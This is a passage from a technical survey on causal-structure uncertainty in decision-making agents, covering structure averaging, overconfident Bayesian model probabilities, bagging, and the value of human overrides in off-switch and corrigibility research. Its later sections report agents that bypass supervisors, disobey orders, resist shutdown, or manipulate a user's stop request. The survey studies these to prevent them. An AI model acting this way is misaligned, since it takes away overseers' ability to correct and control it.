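Bellot's second layer of instability comes from how an agent reduces a posterior to one number. The agent can use the effect in the most probable model (a selected-structure estimate) or average the effect over the whole posterior (a structure-averaged estimate). Bellot proves that an arbitrarily small change in the data distribution can make the selected-structure estimate jump, while the structure-averaged estimate changes continuously.

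The proof uses two models with the same graph. In the first, the outcome is Y = f(X, Z) + noise. The second adds a term that matters only where data are scarce:

Y = f(X, Z) + A · exp(−k · p(X, Z)) + noise

where p(X, Z) is the density of the data at that point. In Bellot's illustration A is 5 and k is 25. Where the density is 0.2, the extra term is 0.03, which is hard to notice. Where the density is 0.01, it is 3.9. The second model could describe a plant whose pipes fail at pressures that operators almost never used.

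The two models' effects differ by A times the average of exp(−k · p(x, z)) over the population. If a tenth of the population lies where action x almost never occurred, and the extra term is negligible elsewhere, the gap is about 0.5. If a slight shift in the data then lowers the first model's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the estimate from the more probable model jumps by 0.5, while the probability-weighted average of the two models' estimates moves by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

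Analysts often select a single model without saying so. Bellot shows that two standard methods, regression and inverse propensity weighting (which gives more weight to records whose action was unlikely), can be read as picking a best-fitting model and reporting its effect. A program that computes a full posterior over graphs but reports the effect from only the most probable graph can be read the same way.

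Bellot explains the difference through loss functions, which define the quantity an estimate is chosen to minimize. Selecting the most probable model minimizes the chance of picking the wrong one, but ignores the size of the resulting error in the effect. Averaging minimizes the expected squared error in the effect. At the water plant with p = 0.49, the selected estimate is 0, which is right 51% of the time and has an expected squared error of 0.49 × 0.36 = 0.18. The average, 0.294, is never right, but its expected squared error is about half as large, 0.09.

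An agent with two well-separated structures, the case that matters most here, should not expect the posterior median to be steadier than selection. Bellot also counts the median among the stable summaries, arguing that it too depends on the effect rather than the identity of the model, but a tiny change in p can make it jump. When p is 0.49, more than half of the probability is at 0, so the median is 0. When p is 0.51, the median is about 0.58. The jump occurs because the median minimizes the expected absolute error, which at p = 0.5 is practically the same for every value between 0 and about 0.6. The median moves continuously only if the posterior has no gap where the median falls.

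### Equally wrong models take turns

The average is only as stable as the probabilities used to weight the structures. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have long suspected that Bayesian model probabilities are too extreme. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, of five species of great ape, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 based on 739 sites in the genome, and later analyses sometimes gave conflicting trees probabilities close to 1.

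Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, reproduced the problem with a coin. The coin is fair, but the only candidate models say that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. With enough tosses, one model usually becomes nearly certain, and chance determines which, even though both are equally wrong and a probability of 1/2 for each would seem reasonable. This happens because each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and the difference between heads and tails typically grows as the square root of the number of tosses. The posterior probability of each model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 28% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% after a million.

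Making one model slightly better prevents this only when there is a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% model, the worse model still received a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arose only when the models erred in opposite directions. When the 40% and 42% models were compared with each other, the better one won.

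These swings occur only when the models make different predictions about the data. The models with each of the two arrows at the water plant make the same predictions if the noise is Gaussian and the agent uses the BGe score, so p stays at exactly 0.5 in every archive. Markov equivalent graphs are a common example of models with identical predictions, although Yang and Zhu set aside comparisons between such models as unusual in science.

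The swings return when the agent adds assumptions to tell the arrows apart. Suppose it assumes a particular noise shape and, with that shape, both arrows fail to reproduce the plant's records by the same amount. Each record then adds a random amount to the log-odds between the arrows, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. After 10,000 records, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 10. A probability above 0.99 requires log-odds above 4.6, which is 0.46 standard deviations from zero. One of the two arrows therefore gets a probability above 0.99 in about 65% of archives.

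The table shows how this example changes as the archive grows. It leaves out the much smaller uncertainty about the slope. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the estimated side effect across archives.

| Records | Standard deviation of log-odds | Archives in which one arrow exceeds 0.99 | Spread of selected-structure estimate | Spread of structure-averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
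| 100 | 1 | almost none | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 96% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Averaging over structures makes the estimate much more stable with 100 records but hardly any more stable with 10,000, because with 10,000 the average usually consists almost entirely of one structure. When one arrow has a probability above 0.99, the variance formula gives the effect a standard deviation below 0.06, even though a new archive from the same plant could easily move the estimate by 0.6.

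Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in published research. One case was a causal model of how three brain regions interact when people hear speech. The posterior probability that sound enters through one particular region was 1.00, but when Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, some resamples gave equally conclusive support to a different region. In a well-known model of the US economy, one variant had a probability of 0.99. Some variant exceeded 0.99 in 35% of 1,000 resamples, but it was not always the same one, and five different variants did so.

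For linear regressions with known noise variance, they derived how much the log of the Bayes factor (the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods) varies between datasets. With σ² for the noise variance that both models assume and σ*² for the true one,

Var(log B) = σ*² · d² / σ⁴ + σ*⁴ · q / (2σ⁴)

where d is the distance between the two models' best predictions and q measures the flexibility they do not share. How wrong the models are doesn't appear directly. What matters is how differently they are wrong, so a few widely separated candidates are riskier than many overlapping ones. Underestimating the noise makes things worse. An agent that assumes half the true noise variance doubles the standard deviation of its log-odds, and if that takes it from 10 to 20, one model exceeds 0.99 in 82% of datasets instead of 65%.

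### Why the two results are compatible

Bellot proves that an estimate averaged over structures is stable, while the work on misspecified models implies that it can swing between extremes. The conditions of Bellot's theorem suggest that both are right, although Bellot does not prove this.

The guarantee applies to two data distributions separated by a total variation distance of ε, provided that n · ε tends to 0. The effective sample size, n, sets how strongly the posterior responds to the data. The average effect differs between the two distributions by at most a constant times n · δₙ · ε, where δₙ measures how closely the posterior has concentrated on models that fit.

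If n is the number of records, ordinary sampling noise is far too large to meet this condition. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005, so n × ε is about 50. Sampling noise shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so n × ε grows at least as fast as √n. The log-odds between equally wrong models also spread out as fast as √n. Bellot scores a model by its distance from the data instead of by the probability of the records, but sampling noise also moves that distance by about 1/√n.

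Replacing even one record gives n × ε = 1. In the coin example, turning one tail into a head multiplies the odds by 2.25, which can move a probability from 0.50 to 0.69. The probability changes continuously with the data distribution, but so steeply that replacing one record, the smallest change possible in a real archive, makes a visible difference.

A sharper bound in the same paper doesn't close the gap. To a first approximation, it limits the movement of the average to the posterior standard deviation of the effect times the posterior standard deviation of the change in log-likelihood. This product becomes small when the posterior settles on one effect. If the plant's posterior is evenly split, the first standard deviation is 0.3, and a new archive that shifts the log-odds by 10 makes the second 5. Their product is 1.5, but the two structures' effects are only 0.6 apart, so the bound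 doesn't rule out any movement between them. Bellot also notes that one of the regularity conditions behind the rate n · δₙ · ε "may not hold generally".

The guarantee does apply if n stays fixed while the archive grows, because ε then shrinks. An agent can keep n fixed by updating less on its data than Bayes' rule prescribes.

### Bagging, tempering and combining graphs

Raising the likelihood to a power below 1, called the learning rate, weakens the response. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They had found that ordinary Bayesian averaging can favour ever larger regression models as data accumulate, if the analysis assumes even scatter and the real scatter is uneven. In the water-plant example with 10,000 records, a learning rate of 0.1 would cut the standard deviation of the log-odds from 10 to 1, and the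 spread of the averaged estimate from 0.28 to 0.12. But a low learning rate weakens good evidence equally. If one structure were correct and led by log-odds of 20, an agent using a rate of 0.1 would give it a probability of only 0.88.

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) studies a remedy based on resampling. The agent draws M records at random, with replacement, from its N records and computes the posterior from them. It repeats this about 100 times and averages the probabilities. If a slightly different set of records would have favoured another structure, some of the resamples will favour it too, and the average will give that structure some weight.

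Huggins and Miller proved that when two models are equally wrong and have no free parameters, the ordinary posterior probability of each model tends to 0 or 1, with equal chance, as the dataset grows. If each bootstrap dataset is as large as the original (M = N), the bagged posterior probability is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it falls outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99 in only 2% of datasets. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the bagged probability tends to 1/2. They extended these results to models with free parameters. Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. If the better model's expected lead in log-likelihood equals one standard deviation, the ordinary posterior puts nearly all its probability on the worse model in 16% of large datasets, while the bagged posterior with M = N gives the better model a probability below 0.1 in about 1%.

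Their default is M = N^0.95, and they suggest N^0.75 when the models are probably far from the truth and data are plentiful. For the water plant's 10,000 records, N^0.75 gives resamples of 1,000, which would cut the spread of the averaged estimate from 0.28 to about 0.06. In experiments on regression and on evolutionary trees, bagging gave more consistent results across datasets when every model was wrong. When one model was right, the bagged posterior was slightly less confident than the ordinary one. Bagging doesn't change the result for two Markov equivalent arrows with equal scores, because every resample returns the same 0.5.

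Another approach combines graphs from different search algorithms. In *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit each candidate graph to half of the data, weight it by how well it predicts the other half, and average the weights over many random splits. They tested this method, DAGgr, on simulated graphs of 100 variables with 250 records. They compared it with DAGBag, which learns a graph from each of many resamples and combines the graphs without weighting by predictive performance. The table gives the average number of wrong, missing or reversed arrows.

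| Type of graph | DAGgr | DAGBag | Best single algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Hub (one variable causes all the others) | 2.4 | 31.5 | 0.2 |
| Chain | 1.1 | 10.3 | 1.1 |

DAGgr made far fewer errors than DAGBag on hubs and chains, and using it did not require knowing in advance which algorithm would do best. The best algorithm varied with the type of graph, and the one that did best on random graphs made 39 errors on chains. But most of the gain came from selecting a good algorithm rather than from averaging. On random graphs a single algorithm received 97.8% of the weight, and on chains a different one received 99.3%. On hubs, where three algorithms shared the weight, the combined graph was worse than the graph from the best of the three.

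The simulations also gave every variable the same noise variance, which makes causal direction identifiable. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined model predicts almost as well as the best candidate, but the theorem covers predictions of the recorded variables, not the effects of interventions. Models with different arrows can fit the water-plant records equally well and still imply different effects of changing the pumps.

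### Thresholds bring the jumps back

Combining causal graphs can also produce an invalid one. Suppose three graphs each have a weight of 1/3: X → Y → W, Y → W → X, and W → X → Y. Each of the arrows X → Y, Y → W and W → X appears in two of them, so its weight is 2/3. An agent that keeps every arrow with a weight above one half will keep all three and get a cycle. Wu and colleagues prove that a threshold of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of variables, always prevents cycles. With three variables the threshold is 2/3, so the agent keeps none of these arrows. With 100 variables the threshold is 0.99.

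Any such threshold makes the estimate discontinuous again. With two variables, the threshold is 1/2. If the probability that pressure causes leaks is 0.49, the combined graph has no arrow from pressure to leaks and the estimated side effect is 0. At 0.51, the graph includes the arrow with its averaged strength, 0.51 × 0.6, and the estimate jumps to 0.31. Ni's pooled intervals can also jump, because a causal order enters or leaves the set when its test result crosses a cutoff.

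If the agent keeps the average as it is, the jump still occurs later, when the agent must choose whether to raise the pressure. It raises the pressure when the estimated side effect is below 0.2, so a change from 0.201 to 0.199 reverses the action. Near that point, the agent expects almost the same payoff from either choice, but raising the pressure actually produces either a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 0.4. In the example with log-odds of standard deviation 10, an agent that averages would raise the pressure for 47% of archives, compared with 50% for an agent that selects the likelier arrow. For either agent, two independent archives from the same plant would lead to different actions about half of the time.

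Bagging with resamples of 1,000 would make the agent's action much more consistent. Only about 6% of archives would lead the agent to raise the pressure, and two archives would lead to different actions about 11% of the time. But if pressure does not cause leaks, the agent would then forgo a gain of 0.2 almost every time.

A stable estimate moves little when the data change, but it can still be far from the truth. Bellot warns that a bad prior or too narrow a set of models produces a "stably wrong" estimate. At the water plant, this can happen if the prior is unsuitable or the candidate structures omit pipe age, however large the archive is. Resampling cannot reveal these errors because every resample repeats them, though it can reveal the kind of overconfidence that Oelrich and colleagues found, because the estimates then differ between resamples.

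## What is a human override worth when the causal structure is uncertain?

An agent that can't tell whether pressure causes leaks could let someone who knows veto the action. But it has to calculate the value of this override from its own causal model, so an error in p, its probability that pressure causes leaks, also distorts its reasons for accepting a veto.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which yields utility U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, but it is uncertain about U, which the human knows.

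A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. Without the human, the robot has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of its average estimate of U. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from deferring to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of free information, because the human's decision reveals whether U, the action's utility to the human, is positive. But the decision has to depend on U. If chance triggered the off switch, as in a lightning strike, waiting would yield only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by deciding alone.

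In the original game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants. The water-plant agent knows that raising the pressure is worth 0.2 and each unit of leakage is worth −1, but it is unsure what the pressure does. The formula still applies, because it depends only on the agent's beliefs about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of the human's preferences can still choose a disastrous action if it lacks a fact the human has. But the assumption that the human knows more than the agent is harder to defend here. People often know their own preferences better than a machine does, whereas a plant supervisor may know no more about the pipes than the agent.

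### What a veto is worth at the water plant

Suppose the supervisor knows the true causal structure. If the agent proposes raising the pressure, the supervisor allows it only when it is harmless, so the expected payoff is 0.2(1 − p). Alone, the agent expects 0.2 − 0.6p if it raises the pressure and 0 if it doesn't. The value of the override is the difference:

- 0.4p when p is below one third  
- 0.2(1 − p) when p is above one third

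In the first case, the agent would raise the pressure on its own, and the supervisor sometimes prevents a loss of 0.4. In the second, the agent would leave the pumps alone, and the supervisor sometimes permits it to act, for a gain of 0.2. The value of the supervisor's answer peaks at 0.133 when p is one third, because the agent's two options are closest in expected value there, even though doubt about the structure is greatest at p = 0.5.

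An agent with the plant's records could end up with p = 0.1, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on its prior. The table compares these agents with one that has settled on a harmless structure.

| p | Agent's choice without a human | Value of the override, as the agent calculates it | Actual value if pressure causes leaks | Actual value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raise the pressure | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
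| 0.1 | Raise the pressure | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Leave the pumps alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | Leave the pumps alone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |

If pressure causes leaks in half of a large group of plants with the same records, a veto is worth 0.2 on average to the agent with p = 0.1, five times what it calculates. The agent with p = 0.5 correctly calculates 0.1. An agent's overconfidence that an action is safe therefore makes an override more valuable but leads the agent to underestimate that value.

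### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the supervisor judges correctly with probability q, whichever structure is true. If the agent defers, its expected payoff is

0.2(1 − p)q − 0.4p(1 − q)

At p = 0.5 this equals 0.3q − 0.2. The agent would get 0 by leaving the pumps alone, so deferring is better only if q is above two thirds. At p = 0.1 the agent expects 0.14 from raising the pressure without asking, so q has to exceed 0.82. At p = 0.75, q has to exceed 0.86. When p is exactly one third, any supervisor who is right more than half the time is worth consulting. As p approaches 0, the required accuracy approaches 100%, which agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who might be wrong.

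Bayes' rule gives the same thresholds. If a supervisor with q = 0.9 vetoes the action, an agent that started at p = 0.1 moves to p = 0.5 and agrees to leave the pumps as they are. An agent that started at p = 0.05 moves only to 0.32, just below one third, so it would still prefer to raise the pressure. In this model, an agent that would otherwise act defers only if a veto would change its mind.

A supervisor who is right 75% of the time is worth consulting only when p is between 0.14 and 0.6. Outside that range, the agent decides alone. Above 0.6, it leaves the pumps as they are and may miss a gain, but below 0.14 it raises the pressure without asking, which is the case an off switch is meant for.

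For imperfect humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They found that

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's preferred choice. Uncertainty about U favours waiting if the human responds to U, while a strong expectation that U is positive or negative counts against waiting. But doubt about causal structure doesn't follow a bell curve. At the plant, U is either −0.4 or 0.2. If we replace them with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation, the value of a perfect veto falls from 0.10 to 0.08 at p = 0.5, and from 0.04 to 0.02 at p = 0.1.

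Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell-curve assumption. They showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the best choice depends on only five numbers. These are the probability P⁺ that U is at least 0, the average values e⁺ and e⁻ of U when it is and isn't, and the human's chances r⁺ and r⁻ of judging correctly in those two cases. With P⁻ = 1 − P⁺, the expected utility of waiting is

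P⁺ · r⁺ · e⁺ + P⁻ · (1 − r⁻) · e⁻

(The printed theorem has r⁻ in place of 1 − r⁻, but its proof has the correct term.) Waiting beats acting at once if the losses the human prevents outweigh the gains the human wrongly blocks:

P⁻ · r⁻ · |e⁻| > P⁺ · (1 − r⁺) · e⁺

The two accuracies matter separately because people may take more care when more is at stake. A supervisor who vetoes 88% of harmful increases but approves only 73% of harmless ones is worth 0.05 to the agent with p = 0.5. The agent with p = 0.1 would bypass the same supervisor, because it expects the supervisor to prevent losses of 0.035 but block gains of 0.049.

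A designer might respond by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens a robot's incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. In the plant example, suppose good evidence supports p = 0.02, but the designer fixes p at one third. The agent will then defer to a supervisor who is right 75% of the time, and its expected payoff will fall from 0.188 to 0.145.

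### Agents that keep only one answer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that these models leave out how the robot learns what the human wants, which led them to build a richer model. They also find it artificial that Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken human as someone trying to minimize utility. That objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with two options every mistake means choosing the worse one.

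In their game, the human first sends the robot a message containing choices between pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the message to estimate the human's utility function, with a probability distribution over the functions that could have produced those choices. It then adopts a new option, keeps the existing one, or defers. The human's choices can be noisy, both in the message and in the final decision. The results depend on whether the robot is still uncertain:

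| | Robot is certain of the human's utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses the better option | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human's choices are noisy | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least that of each alternative |

If communication reduces the payoff at all, a robot in the left column never defers, even to a perfect human. An uncertain agent defers only if the override is worth more than that reduction. If an inspection at the plant reduces the payoff by 0.06, the agent with p = 0.5 will ask for one, but the agents with p = 0.1 and p = 0.75 won't.

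Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Three other types, which approximated the whole distribution over utility functions in different ways, deferred in some cases and made similar decisions to one another. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty was enough to give a robot an incentive to defer.

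These simulations concerned preferences, but the same reasoning applies to causal graphs. If p = 0.49, an agent that keeps only the more probable answer treats the pressure as harmless and calculates an override value of 0, while an agent that keeps both possibilities calculates 0.102. Estimating impact from only the most probable structure can therefore remove an agent's incentive to defer, even when the two possibilities are almost equally likely.

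### Where the human's decision comes from

The supervisor's decision has causes too, and the agent may be wrong about them. The decision depends on the true causal structure if the supervisor inspects the pipes, but on p if the supervisor only reads the agent's report. Other supervisors may decide at random or approve everything. The table shows what each kind of supervisor is worth if the agent proposes raising the pressure and does whatever the supervisor decides.

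| What the supervisor does | Value at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the pipes and always judges correctly | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Reads only the agent's report and follows its estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes half of all proposals at random | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Approves every proposal | 0 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the veto gives the agent no new information about the pipes. Reanalysing the same 10,000 records wouldn't help either, because they look the same under every candidate structure. The supervisor has to contribute something the agent doesn't have, such as an inspection or an engineer's knowledge of how pipes fail.

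An agent that wrongly believes its supervisor checks each action can do worse than one working alone. Suppose the supervisor approves everything, but the agent believes that the supervisor inspects the pipes and is right 90% of the time. If the agent starts at p = 0.5, the approval lowers its p to 0.1, so it raises the pressure and loses 0.1 on average. The opposite mistake would lead an agent to ignore a well-founded veto. Past vetoes are a poor guide to which kind of supervisor the agent has, because a vetoed action never happens and leaves no outcome to check.

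In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. They proved that the AI can do as well as possible without ever deferring if the human's observations add nothing to its own, and by always deferring if its observations add nothing to the human's. Neither result requires the human or the AI to know everything.

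When each has private information, always deferring can be a mistake even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files, which suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which kind of code it has, and only the human knows which system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

| | Old-style code | New-style code |
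|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs old-style code without asking and waits only with new-style code, the pair's average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The human can then also infer which code the AI has from whether it waits.

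Giving the human more information can even make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always defers when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the AI does best by running one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues found similar effects when they let the AI send short messages. But if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal plan. For the water plant, this suggests giving the supervisor the agent's data and candidate structures as well as its conclusion. A report of "estimated side effect 0.06" leaves out most of what a supervisor would need to combine with an inspection.

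The agent may also be able to influence the veto. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a chatbot whose conversation benefits the user half of the time and harms the user otherwise. Continuing is worth 1 or −1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0. Without manipulation, the user asks to stop exactly when the conversation is harmful, so an obedient chatbot produces an average value of 0.5. If the chatbot manipulates the user into making the opposite request and then obeys it, the average is −0.5. Obedience protects the user only if the request is caused by the user's interests and not by the chatbot's manipulation.

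Carey uses causal graphs to identify such incentives but notes that this requires knowing the causal structure of the interaction. If an agent or a reviewer leaves out the arrow from the chatbot's messages to the user's request, they will miss the possibility of manipulation.

### When no veto can change the agent's mind

So far, the agent has given some probability to the true structure. An agent with p = 0 treats every veto as a mistake, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a similar failure in agents that learn human values. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

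In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of cases, the error coincides with the −50 outcome, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each and can add no more than 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

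Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent believes continuing is better than stopping. Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the agent disobeys. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal without passing through a state where the button works, it will, and the loss returns.

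Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working agent switches itself off, and the average is 0. Carey also tests a reward equal to what the agent would expect if it continued from the point where the button is available. Whether this safeguard works depends on a small detail of the environment, because the agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward and avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase it.

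The water-plant agent can end up in the same position without a sign error. Its values and arithmetic can be right, but none of its candidate structures includes an arrow from pressure to leaks. Adding a structure with that arrow, at a small probability p, helps only if p is large enough for a veto to change the agent's decision. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, p has to be above 0.053.

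*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines less extreme errors. In its setup, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot uses them to infer how much the human values different features of the actions, then decides whether to obey. With a correct model, the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot can eventually do better by disobeying the mistaken orders, and it has more to gain the more mistakes the human makes.

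The advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that were missing some features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. A robot without the relevant feature can't represent the reason for an order, so it may treat a sensible order as an error. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model. Although they varied the human's values rather than the causal graph, their advice is consistent with the case for including doubtful arrows.

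They also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. A robot that adopts whatever values best explain its orders should almost always agree with the first order it receives, since some set of values can usually justify a single order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period of ten orders and checks how often its model would have agreed with each order taken by itself. If the rate is too low, it suspects that its model is wrong and continues to obey. In simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey (2017) objects that an agent that can detect some modelling errors will still resist correction when it has errors it cannot detect.

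The alternative is to make deference independent of the agent's estimates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function meets all five standard criteria for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in every environment where an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. It proposes ranking several reward functions in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. This would stop the agent from weighing a veto against a gain of 0.2. But the agent still needs to predict which actions would disable the off switch. If its causal graph has no arrow from the plant's power supply to the stop button, it could cut the power without expecting to disable the button.

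### Predicting what happens after an override

In the off-switch game, a veto always leads to a known payoff of 0. A real override might close a valve, hand control to an operator, or change some other variable that the agent has never seen anyone set from outside. The agent can then be uncertain about the override's effect even if it knows exactly what its own actions do.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example of this gap. A medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has correctly learned how each treatment affects recovery and how recovery goes together with blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Two structural causal models agree on everything the AI has learned, but they disagree about these patients:

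| | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Z set to 1, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Z set to 1, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

In ordinary operation, only 40% of patients have Z = 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their Z to 1, so the models can make any predictions about them. The patients who already have Z = 1 all recover with B, and half of them (20% of all patients) recover with A. If the other 60% all recovered with A and none with B, then with Z set to 1 for everyone, B's recovery rate would be 40 percentage points lower than A's. In the opposite case, it would be 80 points higher, so the data don't rule out either treatment as the better one.

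Bellot and colleagues use such models to study what an outside observer can infer about an AI. They assume that the AI makes the best decisions according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. Even so, an observer who watches the AI choose B and sees the results can't tell what it will choose once someone sets Z to 1. They give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision in a new environment. An observer who knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, can never rule out any decision.

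The same limit applies to the AI's beliefs about whether its decisions are fair or harmful. For one standard definition of fairness, the AI's behaviour doesn't usefully constrain what it could believe. Behaviour partly constrains its beliefs about counterfactual harm. In the medical example, the Fréchet bounds allow B to harm anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients compared with A. An observer can therefore conclude that the AI doesn't believe B harms half of patients, but can't tell whether it believes B harms any.

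These theorems concern observers and take the AI's internal model as given, but with a little more reasoning we can infer that the AI has the same problem. Both models fit all the data on its own decisions, so an AI that learned only from those data would have no evidence for choosing between them. Its choice would depend on its prior or on how its training procedure fills gaps.

That choice can determine whether an override looks helpful. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI's plan by adding the second drug, and the patient stays on treatment B. In the first model, recovery rises from 60% to 80%, so the override is worth 0.2. In the second, recovery falls to 40%, so the override is worth −0.2, and an AI using this model would have a reason to resist. If the AI could change the treatment after the override and knew which one to choose, recovery would be 80% in both models.

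The water-plant agent could face this problem even after learning exactly how pressure affects leaks. If an operator overrides it by closing a valve that nobody has closed before, the agent can't predict the result from what it knows about the pumps. Bellot and colleagues show that data from environments where people have set some of the other variables can narrow the range of possible predictions. To judge an override correctly, the agent would therefore need training data that includes similar overrides and their outcomes, or its designers would have to supply the missing causal knowledge.

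## Should an agent average over structures, assume the worst, or act only on certified estimates?

When nobody who knows the pipes is available to veto its action, the water-plant agent has to decide alone. Raising the pressure still loses 0.4 if pressure causes leaks and gains 0.2 if it doesn't, so the agent needs a rule for choosing an action based on p, its probability that pressure causes leaks. The table shows the agent's expected payoff under four rules, calculated from its own p.

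| Rule | Raises the pressure when | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likelier structure | p is below 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Average over structures | p is below 1/3 | 0.188 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Assume the worst of every structure with a probability of at least 0.05 | p is below 0.05 | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Assume the worst of all structures | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No rule beats averaging in any column, because averaging maximizes this quantity. A more cautious rule can be better only if p is wrong or if the payoff gives some losses too little weight.

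### The case for averaging

Kaptein compares averaging with selection for two variables and two possible arrows. Selection takes the best action for the likelier structure. Averaging takes the action a that minimizes

Σ_i P(G_i | D) · E[L(a, G_i, θ_i) | G_i, D]

where D is the data, L is the loss and θ_i stands for the link strengths in graph G_i. Kaptein proves that this is the best possible rule if the true structure is a candidate and the agent's prior matches the process that generates the world. The proof is short, because the posterior then gives each structure the right weight and the rule minimizes the weighted loss by definition. A second theorem, which Kaptein calls frequentist, covers the average loss over many problems drawn from the same process. It offers no protection to a particular plant where pressure does cause leaks.

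According to Kaptein, averaging helps when the structure is quite uncertain, when the structures call for different actions, and when the loss is sensitive to the action. A proposed lower bound on the benefit combines these conditions:

benefit ≥ κ · Δ · min{P(G_1 | D), P(G_2 | D)} · P_err

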